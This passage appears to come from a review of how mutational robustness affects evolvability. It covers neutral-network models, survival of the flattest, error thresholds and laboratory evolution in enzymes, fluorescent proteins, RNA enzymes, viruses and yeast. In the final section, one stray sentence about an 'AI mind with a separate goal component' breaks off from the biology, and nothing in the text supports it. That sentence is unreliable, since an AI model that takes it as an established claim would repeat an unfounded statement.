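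| Robustness *q* | New adaptable genotypes per generation | Chance of the useful phenotype per offspring of an adaptable parent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.00018 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.00010 |
| 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.00002 |

Raising *q* from 0.1 to 0.5 increases the supply fivefold and cuts the chance per offspring by less than half. Raising it from 0.5 to 0.9 less than doubles the supply but cuts the chance by four fifths. Added robustness therefore helps adaptation most when robustness is low.

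Draghi and colleagues kept *N*, *μ* and *P* at these values and compared three neighbourhood sizes. With *K* = 100, every genotype borders on every phenotype. All individuals are therefore adaptable from the start and a larger supply has no benefit, so robustness always slows adaptation. The expected wait in generations is *P*/(*Nμ*(1 − *q*)), which is 10 at *q* = 0, 20 at 0.5 and 100 at 0.9.

Populations of intermediate robustness adapted fastest both when *K* = 30 and when *K* = 5. A population with no robustness cannot accumulate neutral genotypes, so all its members have the same neighbourhood. If *K* = 5, there is a 95% chance that this neighbourhood lacks the useful phenotype, in which case the population will never find it. The best level of robustness was higher for *K* = 5 than for *K* = 30, because adaptable genotypes are rarer when neighbourhoods are small.

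### How much diversity is enough

With *K* = 5 and *P* = 100, a single genotype has a 5% chance of bordering on the useful phenotype. If a population contains *n* neutral genotypes with independent neighbourhoods, the chance that at least one borders on it is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is 40% for ten genotypes and 92% for fifty.

This calculation leaves out the second effect of robustness, which is to make each adaptable individual less likely to mutate to the useful phenotype. Suppose a population could maintain fifty genotypes only by raising its robustness from 0.5 to 0.95. It would very probably contain adaptable individuals, but each would do so only a tenth as often as before.

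RNA neighbourhoods contain a far smaller share of the alternative shapes. For sequences of 40 letters, Draghi and colleagues estimated that *K* is about 19 and *P* is more than 60,000, so *K*/*P* is at most about 0.0003. At that ratio, fifty independent genotypes have less than a 2% chance of bordering on a given shape, and an even chance takes about 2,200. The number is higher for real RNA because the neighbourhoods of related sequences overlap. By the same estimates, a neutral mutation replaces only about 30% of a sequence's neighbourhood. The model also treats all the alternatives as equally likely, so it makes common RNA shapes look harder to find than they are and rare ones easier.

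Despite these simplifications, the model accurately predicted the behaviour of simulated RNA populations, which also adapted fastest at intermediate robustness. Its other strong assumptions also seem to matter little. Draghi and colleagues let neighbourhoods overlap, let *K* and *q* vary across the network, tied *K* to *q*, and made the alternative phenotypes moderately harmful instead of lethal. None of these changes removed the advantage of intermediate robustness.

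A later simulation followed RNA populations through many improvements. In *Epistasis Increases the Rate of Conditionally Neutral Substitution in an Adapting Population*, Draghi, Parsons and Plotkin (2011) gave populations of 72-letter molecules a new target shape and let them adapt for 15,000 generations. More than 80% of the populations soon had no member that a single mutation could improve, but most of these were stuck only temporarily. In 20 of the runs, the researchers identified 57 established mutations that made improvement possible again, and 55 of them were neutral. In these runs, as in the model, neutral mutations brought populations within one mutation of an improvement.

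### Larger populations and higher mutation rates

The advantage of intermediate robustness also depends on population size and mutation rate. Draghi and colleagues found that increasing either one brings the waiting time closer to the simple expectation that robustness always slows adaptation. This is probably because a large population with many mutations contains some adaptable individuals even when its robustness is low. A shortage of such individuals then no longer limits adaptation, so it matters more that robustness lowers the chance of taking the last step.

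Draghi and colleagues found the opposite for evolvability in the broad sense, which they measured as the number of different phenotypes that mutation produces in each generation. A larger population or a higher mutation rate strengthens the benefit of some robustness, because extra mutants increase the variety only if their parents have different neighbourhoods, which requires neutral diversity. So the same change to a population can make robustness more useful for producing variety and less useful for finding one particular phenotype quickly. They conclude that experiments should compare many levels of robustness, because a comparison between one robust strain and one fragile strain could favour either.

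### Why populations become robust

An intermediate level of robustness may be best for future adaptation, but natural selection cannot favor that level for its future usefulness. Robustness can still spread because it benefits the next few generations. *Evolution of mutational robustness* (Wilke and Adami, 2003) illustrates this with two strains that copy themselves equally fast. One mutation in ten is neutral in strain A and one in five in strain B, and all the others are lethal. If half of all offspring carry a mutation, 55% of A's offspring survive and 60% of B's, so B grows about 9% faster per generation. If nearly every offspring carries a mutation, B grows about twice as fast. B has this advantage even if the environment never changes and neither strain needs a new trait.

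The same process works within a single neutral network. *Neutral Evolution of Mutational Robustness* (van Nimwegen, Crutchfield and Huynen, 1999) assumes that all genotypes on the network are equally fit and that those off it are much less fit. A genotype with many neutral neighbours loses fewer offspring to harmful mutations and gains more members when its neighbours mutate into it. In a large population, each genotype's share of the population eventually becomes proportional to the combined share of its neutral neighbours, so a genotype is common if it has many neutral neighbours that are themselves common.

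In the toy map from the previous section, this rule puts about 26% of a population with shape A at 0000 and about 12% at 0100, whereas each would have 20% if the population were spread evenly. The average number of neutral neighbours per individual rises from 2 to 2.14, and the average number of new shapes an individual can reach falls from 2 to 1.86. The population therefore becomes slightly more robust, while its members become somewhat less evolvable.

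The effect was larger in an RNA network of 51,028 sequences, each 18 letters long. Each sequence has 54 neighbours, and the average across the network was 12.0 neutral neighbours. The theory predicted that an evolving population would reach an average of 15.7 neutral neighbours, about 31% more. Simulated populations reached that value whether they started from a sequence with 5 neutral neighbours or one with 24.

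This happens only if the population size multiplied by the mutation rate is well above 1. When the product is far below 1, the population moves through the network almost as a single genotype and spends equal time at every point. In the RNA simulations, average robustness stayed near the network average when the product was below 1, and reached its full value only when the product was about 500.

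Bloom, Lu and colleagues tested the prediction with cytochrome P450, an enzyme, in *Evolution favors protein mutational robustness in sufficiently large populations* (2007). They held 22 populations to a single gene each, and in one large population they screened 435 mutants every generation. The mutation rate was the same in every population, and the proteins had to keep at least 75% of the original enzyme's activity. At the end, 50% of random mutants from the large population still worked, compared with 39% from the single-gene populations. The large population's proteins were also more stable, which probably explains the difference. There was only one large population, but the size of the effect agreed with the theory. Bloom and colleagues estimate that many viruses and some bacteria meet the condition in nature, whereas humans and other multicellular organisms probably don't.

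The prediction also has limits that later accounts often omit. Altenberg (2015), in *Fundamental Properties of the Evolution of Mutational Robustness*, noted that van Nimwegen and colleagues gave numerical examples but no general proof that a population becomes more robust than the network average. He proved this result when mutation between any two genotypes is equally likely in both directions, genotypes off the network leave no offspring, and genotypes on the network differ in robustness. If mutation favours genotypes with few neutral neighbours, the population can end up less robust than the network average.

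Selection for other kinds of robustness may also contribute. *Genes Confer Similar Robustness to Environmental, Stochastic, and Genetic Perturbations in Yeast* analyses data on deleting nearly every gene that yeast can live without. Deletions that changed robustness to mutation generally also changed robustness to the environment and to random noise inside the cell. This supports de Visser and colleagues' suggestion that robustness to mutation is often a by-product of selection for other kinds. It is unsettled how much mutational robustness arose this way, and *Mutational robustness and the role of buffer genes in evolvability* describes as highly contested the view that buffering evolved to control genetic variation.

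None of these causes depends on whether robustness will be useful later, so a population can easily become more robust than is best for its later adaptation. Selection for robustness is also strongest in large populations with many mutations, where robustness does less to shorten the wait for a particular phenotype.

### Survival of the flattest

A robust strain can even displace one that copies itself faster. In Wilke and Adami's example, suppose strain A copies itself 1.5 times as fast as the more robust strain B. Strain A wins while mutations are rare, but B wins once more than about 91% of offspring carry a mutation. Biologists call this "survival of the flattest" because they picture fitness as a landscape, where a fast but fragile strain occupies a high, narrow peak and a slower but robust strain occupies a lower, flatter one. Frequent mutations push most of the fast strain's descendants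 down the steep sides of its peak.

Wilke and Adami describe a test with digital organisms, which are computer programs that copy themselves with errors and compete for limited resources. Each of forty strains evolved for 1,000 generations at a low mutation rate and, separately, at a high one, which produced forty pairs. The researchers then ran competitions within the twelve pairs that differed most in copying speed. The strain from the low mutation rate copied itself at least 50% faster in every pair, and more than ten times faster in two of them. It won at low mutation rates in all twelve pairs but lost at high ones.

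In 2003 Wilke and Adami could find no clear demonstration of the effect in a real virus. *Selection for Robustness in Mutagenized RNA Viruses* (Sanjuán, Cuevas and colleagues, 2007) demonstrated it in two populations of vesicular stomatitis virus. One population grew faster under ordinary conditions and won in direct competition. When the researchers added a chemical that causes mutations, its advantage shrank as the dose rose, and the other population won above about 30 micrograms per millilitre. A second chemical had a similar effect.

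To test whether robustness explained the reversal, Sanjuán and colleagues grew 24 lines from each population under conditions that let harmful mutations accumulate. They estimated that a harmful mutation reduced fitness by about 44% on average in the faster virus but by 6% in the slower one. They also found no sign that the slower virus was better at keeping the chemical out of its genome. The experiment compares only two populations with different histories, so it shows that survival of the flattest can happen in a virus but not how common it is.

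### The error threshold

A high mutation rate can also cause a population to lose its fittest genotype. In *Quasispecies Made Simple*, Bull, Meyers and Lachmann (2005) give an example with two genotypes. The fitter genotype has three offspring and the other has two, but the fitter one loses twice as large a share of its offspring to mutation. When it loses half of them and the other loses a quarter, each leaves an average of 1.5 offspring of its own type. The mutation rate at which this happens is the error threshold for the fitter genotype, and at any higher rate the less fit but more robust genotype replaces it.

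For a whole sequence, the usual formula assumes that one sequence of length *L* multiplies *σ* times as fast as all the others, which are equally fit. If each letter mutates with probability *u*, a copy has no errors with probability (1 − *u*)^*L*. The fittest sequence persists only if *σ*(1 − *u*)^*L* is greater than 1, so the threshold is

*u** = 1 − *σ*^(−1/*L*), or roughly ln *σ*/*L*

With *L* = 100 and *σ* = 10, the error threshold is about 0.023 mutations per letter. Longer sequences seem to need more accurate copying. *Bifurcations and Phase Transitions in the Origins of Life* (2025) links this formula to the observation that organisms with longer genomes have lower mutation rates per letter. But *Rigorous mathematical analysis of the quasispecies model* (2017) warns against treating the inverse relation between length and mutation rate as a general law, because the formula holds only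 when a single sequence is fitter than the rest.

That assumption is clearly false for RNA, where selection needs to preserve only the shape. Takeuchi, Poorthuis and Hogeweg (2005), in *Phenotypic error threshold; additivity and epistasis in RNA evolution*, calculated a threshold for the shape instead. If a share *λ* of single-letter changes is neutral, the threshold rises to

*u** = (1 − *σ*^(−1/*L*))/(1 − *λ*)

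In simulations by Takeuchi and colleagues of a 76-letter transfer RNA with *σ* = 10, *λ* rose from 0.31 to about 0.40 as the populations evolved. The formula gives a threshold of 0.030 without neutral changes and 0.050 with *λ* = 0.40. The simulated populations lost the shape at a mutation rate between 0.045 and 0.048, close to the predicted 0.050. An earlier calculation by other researchers had suggested that a modest amount of neutrality could raise the threshold without limit. Takeuchi and colleagues showed that this calculation ignores the fact that copies usually carry several mutations near the threshold, and one harmful mutation is enough to destroy the shape. Robustness therefore raises the mutation rate that a phenotype can survive, but only by a limited amount.

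A population can lose its fittest genotype without going extinct. In the example with two genotypes, both still leave 1.5 faithful copies at the threshold, so the population continues to grow. Altenberg proved that average fitness doesn't suddenly collapse there, despite the name "error catastrophe". Tejero, Marín and Montero (2011), in *The relationship between the error catastrophe, survival of the flattest*, argue that crossing the threshold is itself a case of survival of the flattest. Beyond it, the mutants as a group have the advantage because further mutations harm them less. On this account, natural selection continues, but robustness now matters more than fast reproduction.

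Adaptation also requires a population to keep a useful phenotype once it has found one, and robustness helps it do so. Suppose the new phenotype leaves 1 + *s* times as many offspring as the old one, a share *η* of offspring carry a mutation, and robustness is *q*. The phenotype can spread only if (1 + *s*)(1 − *η*(1 − *q*)) is greater than 1. Rigato and Fusco (2020), in *A heuristic model of the effects of phenotypic robustness in adaptive evolution*, call the lowest robustness that satisfies this condition the critical robustness. For a 10% advantage, it is 0.89 if 80% of offspring carry a mutation and 0.91 if all of them do. If fewer than about 9% carry one, the phenotype can spread without any robustness.

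The simulated populations of 500 and 1,000 adapted consistently when robustness was 0.90 or more, which agreed well with the calculation. But populations with a robustness of 0.99 often did worse than those with 0.90 or 0.95, which the original theory had not predicted. So a population can be too robust even when mutations are so frequent that it needs high robustness to keep its gains.

### Early costs and later benefits

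Because neutral diversity takes time to build up, robustness may slow adaptation at first and help later. Elena and Sanjuán (2008), in *The effect of genetic robustness on evolvability in digital organisms*, tested this by moving digital organisms into an environment that rewarded four new logical tasks in addition to four old ones. They first compared the most robust organism they had evolved with the most fragile. At 0.3 mutations per genome, the fragile organism's descendants were ahead for about 500 updates (the program's unit of time) before the robust organism's descendants overtook them. At a tenth of that mutation rate, the robust organism's descendants took about 6,500 updates to move ahead.

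The robust organism adapted slowly at first for a reason that the model of Draghi and colleagues leaves out. In the new environment, 6.6% of its mutations were beneficial, compared with 0.3% of the fragile organism's, so a shortage of useful mutations could not explain the slow start. Elena and Sanjuán suggest that harmful mutations slowed it down, because each does less damage in a robust organism and selection therefore removes it more slowly. Digital organisms reproduce without sex, so a beneficial mutation that arises alongside harmful ones cannot separate from them and is less likely to spread.

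The later benefit was less consistent across all 62 organisms in the study. In the environment with eight tasks, the correlation between robustness and adaptation eventually became positive at every mutation rate, but it was weak, usually between 0.1 and 0.2. In a harder environment with 77 tasks, the correlation stayed negative at the lowest and highest mutation rates. At the middle rate, it became positive for a while and then faded. The experiment may have been too short for a benefit to appear in the harder environment, but a longer one would not necessarily show whether robustness helps, because the original differences in robustness also tend to disappear over time.

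### When robustness helps

Taken together, the models and simulations suggest that robustness speeds adaptation when four conditions hold:

- The population has standing diversity. Its members have the same phenotype but different genotypes.
- Neighbourhoods are small and varied. Each genotype borders on only a small share of the possible phenotypes (*K* is well below *P*), and neutral mutations change which ones these are.
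- Some mutations still change the phenotype. Beyond an intermediate level, more robustness lengthens the wait for a useful phenotype, and complete robustness prevents it from ever appearing.
- There is enough time. Neutral diversity must accumulate before the population needs the new trait, or the population must survive a slow start while it does.

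## What laboratory evolution shows

Robustness could help a population adapt in two ways. A robust population can accumulate cryptic variation, some of which may lie close to a useful new phenotype ("hidden diversity"). This is the effect studied in Wagner's work on RNA and in the population model of Draghi and colleagues. Robustness can also protect useful mutants ("tolerance"). A mutation that brings a new function often damages the molecule as well, and the mutant's descendants keep acquiring other harmful mutations. The two effects often occur together in nature, but some experiments can separate them.

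### Stability and new functions in an enzyme

A protein is a chain of amino acids that usually has to fold before it can work. In *Protein stability promotes evolvability*, Bloom, Labthavikul and colleagues (2006) compared two versions of the enzyme cytochrome P450. The versions differed at 8 of 464 amino acids and worked about equally well. However, ten minutes at 47°C unfolded half the molecules of the less stable version, while the more stable one had to be heated to 62°C for the same effect.

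The researchers introduced an average of 4.5 random DNA changes into each copy of the gene and examined 522 mutants of each version. Of the stable enzyme's mutants, 61% still folded, compared with 33% of the less stable enzyme's. They then tested for new or improved activity on five substances that the parents acted on weakly or not at all, covering 8,160 combinations of mutant and substance for each version. The stable enzyme produced 13 improved mutants and the less stable one 4.

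If the two versions were equally evolvable, a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in twenty, so the counts alone are only moderate evidence. Particular mutants provide stronger evidence. Neither parent acts on the anti-inflammatory drug naproxen, presumably because the drug is negatively charged and doesn't enter the enzyme's water-repelling pocket. Putting a positively charged amino acid into the pocket gave the stable enzyme activity on naproxen, but lowered the temperature it could withstand by 8°C. The same change in the less stable enzyme produced only inactive, badly folded protein.

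Each set of mutants came from a single starting sequence, so the stable enzyme did better because it tolerated mutations better, not because of hidden diversity. This also shows a weakness in the trade-off argument, which assumed that robustness suppresses good and bad changes about equally. Unlike the molecules in the RNA model, an enzyme usually has to keep its fold to gain a new activity, and many mutations simply stop it folding. Extra stability prevents some of these failures, so a useful mutation can keep its benefit even if it makes the enzyme less stable.

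Bloom and colleagues could not tell whether stability helps new functions more than it helps mutants in general. The stable enzyme produced about 3.3 times as many improved mutants, and the share of its mutants that folded was 1.8 times as high, but 17 improved mutants are too few to show that these ratios differ.

Most natural proteins have little stability to spare, because most mutations reduce it and selection does not directly favour more than the protein needs. In the later work on population size, Bloom and colleagues first evolved a highly active P450 for 16 generations while requiring only moderate activity, and its stability fell. An experiment that starts with an unusually stable enzyme therefore does not show how such an enzyme would evolve.

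### From yellow to green

Zheng, Guo and Wagner (2020), in *Selection enhances protein evolvability by increasing mutational robustness and foldability*, used a single experiment to study how robustness arises and what effects it then has. They put the gene for a jellyfish-derived yellow fluorescent protein into the bacterium *Escherichia coli*. In each round of evolution, they mutated the gene, adding an average of 0.84 amino acid changes per protein, and sorted the cells by how brightly they glowed.

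For the first four rounds, twelve populations differed in how strongly they were selected for yellow. In four, only the brightest 20% or so of cells survived. Another four were under weak selection, and every cell that glowed above the background level survived. The last four had no selection. For the next four rounds, all twelve faced the same strong selection for green, and only the greenest 0.01% of cells survived.

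After the first four rounds, yellow fluorescence had risen by 92.5% under strong selection. Under weak selection it had fallen at first and then stayed level, and without selection it was below 5% of its original value. In the first two rounds of selection for green, the strongly selected populations were significantly greener than the weakly selected ones, and the peak of their emitted light shifted to green sooner. The weakly selected populations had more amino acid changes and more genetic diversity, so they should have evolved green fluorescence sooner if hidden diversity had been the main influence.

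Only two mutations cause the change of colour, together moving the peak from 530 to 512 nanometres. Both spread through all twelve populations. When selection for green began, both were rarer in the strongly selected populations than in the others, although the difference was statistically clear for only one mutation. The strongly selected populations' advantage therefore did not come from starting with more of the necessary mutations.

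They had an advantage because they better tolerated the mutations that came after a colour mutation. In each round a gene had a 53% chance of acquiring at least one new mutation, and other mutations arose 412 times as often as the two that change the colour. A gene with a colour mutation was therefore likely to be damaged elsewhere soon, and its descendants could take over only if the protein tolerated that damage.

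To test for tolerance, Zheng and colleagues took the populations from before selection for green and mutated them once more. They then counted high-green variants, which were cells greener than those with the original protein. These were 3.8 times as frequent in the strongly selected populations as in the weakly selected ones, and 326 times as frequent as in the unselected ones. The second comparison is less informative about robustness because the unselected populations had already accumulated many harmful mutations. Cells that still glowed yellow after the same treatment were 13 times as frequent under strong selection as under no selection, but only 1.24 times as frequent as under weak selection.

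The extra tolerance came mainly from better folding. Five mutations that help the protein fold or stay dissolved had become more common under strong selection, probably because a cell with more correctly folded protein glows more brightly. The researchers compared each mutation's effect with and without further random mutations to find out how much of its later benefit came from robustness. One of the five increased the number of green cells by 6.7% without further mutations and by 39% with them, so robustness accounted for more than 80% of its benefit. The average across the five was over 75%.

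These results support the idea that robustness speeds adaptation, but not the simple explanation that it does so through hidden diversity. The populations with more diversity, and with more copies of the colour mutations, adapted more slowly. Finding the mutations was not the main difficulty, because green was only two mutations away and each increased green fluorescence by itself. The populations also had to keep and spread the new phenotype while mutations continued. Rigato and Fusco's concept of critical robustness addresses this problem, but the model of Draghi and colleagues does not.

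Diversity did increase later, partly because of robustness. During selection for green, the strongly selected populations gained more amino acid changes and more diversity than the others. Four of the common mutations were strongly harmful to the green protein, and over 85% of the variants carrying one of them also carried at least one of the folding mutations. But robustness did not stop selection from removing the most damaging mutations. Before selection for green began, mutations that cut the protein short were about half as common under strong selection as under weak selection.

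Zheng and colleagues used a high mutation rate to observe evolution within a few rounds, and they leave open whether strong selection has the same advantage at low rates. They expect the folding mutations to spread at low rates too, since these mutations also have a direct benefit. Yellow and green fluorescence depend on the same basic fold, so the experiment does not show that robustness would help a protein evolve a different fold.

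Compensating for a protein's defects, rather than making the protein itself more robust, can have the opposite effect. In a related experiment, *E. coli* made green fluorescent protein at either a high level or about a third of that level, and researchers selected for cyan fluorescence for six rounds. Cyan fluorescence rose by up to 17-fold in the populations that made less protein but only about fourfold in those that made more, even though the high-production populations had more of the mutations that change the colour. A cell can glow brightly with a few well-folded proteins or many badly folded ones, so high production hid folding defects from selection, and the protein evolved to fold less well.

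### Hidden diversity in an RNA enzyme

Hidden diversity should matter more when a new phenotype requires several mutations that have little effect on their own. Hayden, Ferrada and Wagner (2011) report such a case in *Cryptic genetic variation promotes rapid evolutionary adaptation in an RNA enzyme*. In each of ten generations, they added about one mutation per molecule to an RNA enzyme and kept the molecules that could still cut their usual RNA target. They ran two lines, one with a chemical that makes folding harder. By the end, more than 99% of the molecules carried mutations but neither line's activity had changed significantly, so both lines had accumulated cryptic variation.

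The researchers then changed the target by replacing the bond that the enzyme cuts with one containing sulphur. They reduced the mutation rate to about 0.16 per molecule and selected both lines, and a sample of the original population, for activity on the new target. At the fifth generation, the line that had evolved without the chemical had adapted about eight times as fast as the original population, and the other line about six times as fast.

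In the sixfold line, the most successful genotype had four mutations and reacted with the new target 2.3 times as fast as the original enzyme. None of these mutations gave a significant advantage on the old target, and one was harmful there. Hayden and colleagues found no molecule with all four before they changed the target, but many in this line already had two or three. After one generation on the new target, no sampled molecule from the original population had three, and only a fraction of a percent had two. Cryptic variation had brought part of the sixfold line close to a combination that became useful only later, as the neutral network account predicts.

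The eightfold line is a less straightforward example because its most successful genotype was inactive on its own and worked only in the presence of other, active RNA enzymes.

This experiment compared a population of an RNA enzyme that had accumulated cryptic variation with a population of the same enzyme that had very little variation. It shows that cryptic variation can speed adaptation, but it did not compare different levels of robustness. Robustness matters here because it allowed the enzyme to accumulate that variation. Zheng and colleagues, by contrast, compared populations that all had some variation.

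The review *Synthetic Approaches as Empirical Tools for Testing Evolutionary Theory* describes an earlier experiment with yellow fluorescent protein that was closer to the RNA design. Populations with cryptic variation evolved fitter and more varied green proteins than populations without it. Some cryptic variation may therefore be valuable even if weakening selection to get more of it is not, because weaker selection also lets harmful mutations accumulate.

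It is hard to predict which hidden genetic differences will prove useful. In *Cryptic genetic variation shapes the adaptive evolutionary potential of enzymes*, Baier, Hong and colleagues (2019) evolved four related enzymes towards the same new function. One began with low fitness but eventually became significantly fitter than the others.

### Hsp90 and the release of cryptic variation

Organisms can also hide variation with a separate buffering mechanism. Rutherford and Lindquist proposed in 1998 that Hsp90, a protein that helps other proteins fold, acts as an evolutionary capacitor, storing genetic variation under normal conditions and releasing it under stress. They had found that stress could expose hidden genetic differences in fruit flies and produce various new body forms. If this happens in nature, it could supply new phenotypes just when the environment changes.

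*Using genomics to characterize evolutionary potential for conservation of wild populations* reports that reducing Hsp90 also reveals hidden variation in thale cress and zebrafish, but describes examples involving other capacitors as rare. The review of synthetic approaches lists some other capacitors: proteins that regulate how cells package DNA, chemical marks on the DNA itself, and prions, which are proteins that can pass on an altered shape.

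Newly released variation may be useless or harmful, so it does not necessarily lead to adaptation. Jiang, Kreitman and Reinitz (2023), in *The effect of mutational robustness on the evolvability of multicellular organisms*, say the evidence that capacitors contribute to adaptation is still debated. They consider the strongest support to be a 2013 cavefish study by Rohner and colleagues, which found that Hsp90-linked changes in eye size had a consistent direction. Hsp90 normally keeps eye size stable in the surface-dwelling populations from which cavefish descend.

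Experiments on natural genetic variation could also exaggerate how well Hsp90 protects organisms from mutation. Jiang and colleagues cite a study of yeast cell shape in which Hsp90 hid the effects of natural variation but exposed those of new mutations that selection had not yet filtered. Selection may explain the difference, because it tends to remove mutations that do visible harm and spare those whose effects Hsp90 hides. Natural variation would then consist mostly of mutations that Hsp90 hides, even if Hsp90 exposed as many new mutations as it hid.

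Cryptic variation may also spread because selection favours its effects on other traits. In the nematode *Caenorhabditis elegans*, *Role of Pleiotropy in the Evolution of a Cryptic Developmental Variation* traces some hidden variation in the development of the egg-laying organ to the gene *nath-10*. The variant responsible also affects sperm number and the rate of egg laying, and gives worms a strong competitive advantage in the laboratory. Selection may have favoured the variant for these other effects, so cryptic variation in a robust trait is not proof of neutral drift.

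### Viruses that differ in robustness

Testing whole organisms requires strains that differ in robustness but are otherwise similar. Montville, Froissart and colleagues obtained such strains from φ6, a virus that infects bacteria, in *Evolution of Mutational Robustness in an RNA Virus* (2005). They let some populations evolve for 300 generations with usually one virus per infected cell, and others with two or three. When viruses share a cell, one virus's working proteins can make up for another's defective ones, which weakens selection for robustness in each virus. As the researchers expected, the viruses that had shared cells were less robust. Outside protection had allowed them to become more fragile, as it had with the abundant fluorescent protein.

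McBride, Ogbunugafor and Turner (2008), in *Robustness promotes evolvability of thermotolerance in an RNA virus*, started one population from each of 12 robust and 12 fragile clones. For 50 generations, they exposed the viruses to 45°C for five minutes every fifth generation. At the start, about 15% of the robust viruses and 13% of the fragile ones survived this heat, a difference that could easily be due to chance. By the end, survival had improved significantly more in the robust populations (*P* = 0.016).

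The 24 clones came from six earlier populations, four from each, so they were not 24 fully independent tests. In the earlier mutation experiment, harmful mutations had reduced average fitness by about 32% in the 12 fragile clones and about 11% in the 12 robust ones, but this difference in robustness was not statistically significant. McBride and colleagues relied on the clearer result from the full set of 60 clones.

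Goldhill, Lee and colleagues ran a follow-up, *Evolvability and robustness in populations of RNA virus Φ6* (2014), using samples of the six populations instead of single clones, so each test began with some genetic diversity. After six days of treatment, all three robust populations survived heat better than before, while the three fragile ones had hardly improved. A single mutation in the enzyme that bursts the host cell caused much of the later gain. It stabilises the enzyme in heat but slows the virus's growth at normal temperatures.

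Goldhill and colleagues' sequencing shows that this mutation took over two of the three robust populations and was still mixed with the original version in the third, although their abstract states that it took over all three. The mutation also took over one fragile population, which ended up as heat-resistant as the robust ones. The experiment is therefore better evidence that robustness gave the viruses a head start than that it gave them a lasting advantage.

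It is unclear whether the robust φ6 viruses benefited from hidden diversity or from tolerance. The robust populations were more diverse, as the hidden-diversity account predicts. But McBride and colleagues started each population from a single clone, so diversity present at the start cannot explain their result. New diversity could still have built up during the 50 generations. The heat experiments alone also do not rule out a higher mutation rate in the robust viruses, an alternative that *Experimental Evolution Studies in Φ6 Cystovirus* considers.

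Other viruses do not always follow the same pattern, as Goldhill and colleagues acknowledge, citing studies by Cuevas and colleagues and by Tokuriki and colleagues. *Effects of Arbovirus Multi-Host Life Cycles on Dinucleotide and Codon Usage Patterns*, a review of viruses that alternate between hosts, reports that in single-host viruses, reducing robustness weakens the virus but increasing it has little effect. This concerns the virus's present performance, not its ability to adapt, but it is another reason not to assume that more robustness is always better.

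### How adaptation changes robustness

Selection for bright yellow fluorescence made a protein more robust, but adaptation can also reduce robustness. Hayden, Weikert and Wagner (2012) found in *Directional Selection Causes Decanalization in a Group I Ribozyme* that a population of RNA enzymes became less robust while adapting to a new optimum, mainly because a less robust genotype took over. *Adaptation of turnip mosaic potyvirus to a specific niche* reports a similar loss in a plant virus, whereas vesicular stomatitis virus has gained robustness while evolving in the laboratory. The fluorescent protein became more robust because the mutations that made it fold better also made the cells brighter. Without such a link, selection for performance may favour a genotype that works better but is less robust.

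The longest experiment on this question also gave a mixed result. For *Mutational robustness changes during long-term adaptation in laboratory budding yeast populations* (2022), Johnson and Desai took 144 clones from twelve yeast populations at six points over 8,000 to 10,000 generations. They introduced a panel of 91 mutations, most of which disrupt genes, into each clone and measured the effects on fitness. In the six populations that evolved in a rich medium at 30°C, the average effect became more harmful over time, so the yeast became less robust. The other six evolved in a different medium at 37°C and showed no consistent trend.

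The effects of individual mutations explain the contrast. In the rich medium, 33 of the 77 mutations with enough data became more harmful or less beneficial in fitter yeast, and only 9 changed in the opposite direction. At 37°C, the split was much more even, at 17 and 13 out of 74.

Johnson and Desai offer an explanation they call speculative. Growth depends on several processes that cannot replace one another, such as copying DNA and building cell walls. As long as copying DNA is the slowest, minor damage to wall building has little effect on growth. If evolution speeds up the copying, wall building may become the limit, and the same damage then slows growth more. They suspect that adaptation at 37°C involved heat tolerance more than these core processes, which could be why robustness showed no consistent decline at that temperature.

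The yeast populations also gained fitness more slowly as the experiment went on, so in the rich medium robustness and the rate of adaptation fell together. The loss of robustness may not have caused the slowdown, because populations usually adapt more slowly once they have made the easiest improvements. A direct test would be to move more robust and less robust clones into the same new environment and compare how quickly they adapt.

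### Molecules, microbes and complex organisms

Most animals and plants reproduce too slowly for experiments like these, so much of the evidence about them concerns hidden variation. House mice typically have 19 whiskers of a particular kind, but the number varies in mice with the *Tabby* mutation. The number of certain bristles on a fruit fly also stays constant unless a mutation disturbs it, but it differs between related species. Even a strongly protected trait can therefore have hidden variation and change over long periods. These observations do not show whether the protection made the change faster or slower.

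Jiang and colleagues studied the question with a computer model in which the same genes control several cell types, so a mutation that improves one cell type tends to spoil others. Populations adapted best at a robustness of about 0.99, compared with about 0.5 in a simpler neutral network model. Lower robustness helped after the environment changed, and higher robustness helped while it stayed constant. The model leaves out development and treats each cell type as either present or absent, so 0.99 is not an estimate for real animals. But it does show that the best level of robustness for a molecule may be far too low for an organism whose genes have many effects.

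The evidence that robustness promotes evolvability is strongest for molecules. Experiments with P450 and fluorescent protein show that robustness can promote useful new phenotypes by helping proteins tolerate mutations, and the RNA enzyme shows that cryptic variation can promote them too. Among microbes, φ6 provides moderate support, but results from other viruses conflict with it. The yeast study shows that long adaptation can erode robustness, but it did not test how this affects evolvability. Microbes can also become more evolvable without becoming more robust, as Barnett and colleagues showed in 2025 with bacteria that evolved a hypermutable locus, a short stretch of the genome that mutates far more often than the rest. In complex organisms, researchers have shown that buffering can hide genetic variation and that stress or mutation can release it, but not that greater robustness generally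 makes these organisms adapt faster.

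## How organisms keep some parts fixed and let others vary

An RNA molecule on a neutral network can gain a new shape only by losing the old one, but an organism has many traits and can keep some while changing others. A bat's finger bones are far longer than a mouse's, yet bats and mice copy their DNA and contract their muscles in almost the same way. Organisms can also combine stability with novelty, then, by concentrating heritable variation in some of their parts. An AI mind with a separate goal component would have to concentrate variation in a similar way.

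The four-digit genotypes show how this differs from neutral drift. If the first two digits determine one trait and the last two another, each trait can have four states. Mutations in only the last two digits can produce all four states of the second trait without changing the first. These mutations are neutral for the first trait, but they bring it no closer to a new state. Whatever the last two digits are, a single mutation can change 00 in the first two only to 01 or 10. In RNA, by contrast, neutral drift is useful because it changes which new shapes are one mutation away.

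Variation can be concentrated at two stages. Draghi and Wagner (2008) distinguish the creation of genetic differences, for example by mutation, from development, which turns them into phenotypic differences. (This is Günter Wagner, not the Andreas Wagner who studied RNA.) Some stretches of the genome may mutate more often than others, and development may make mutations in some places much more likely to produce a viable new trait.

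### Conserved processes and loose links

Animals have kept much of their basic machinery for more than half a billion years. Gerhart and Kirschner (2007), in *The Theory of Facilitated Variation*, call this machinery the conserved core processes. The oldest, such as copying DNA and making proteins, arose about three billion years ago. The cell's internal skeleton arose about two billion years ago, and many of the signals between cells about one billion years ago. About 79% of mouse genes have sequences that date from before the Cambrian period, when most major animal groups first appear in the fossil record. The yeast and human versions of actin, a protein in the cell's skeleton, are 91% identical.

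These processes have changed little because most changes to their working parts are harmful and selection removes them. As a result, much of the genome cannot mutate in useful ways. Gerhart and Kirschner argue that animals could still diversify because the core processes make it easy to change regulation, meaning when, where and how strongly each process operates. On this account, a new trait consists mostly of old processes in a new combination.

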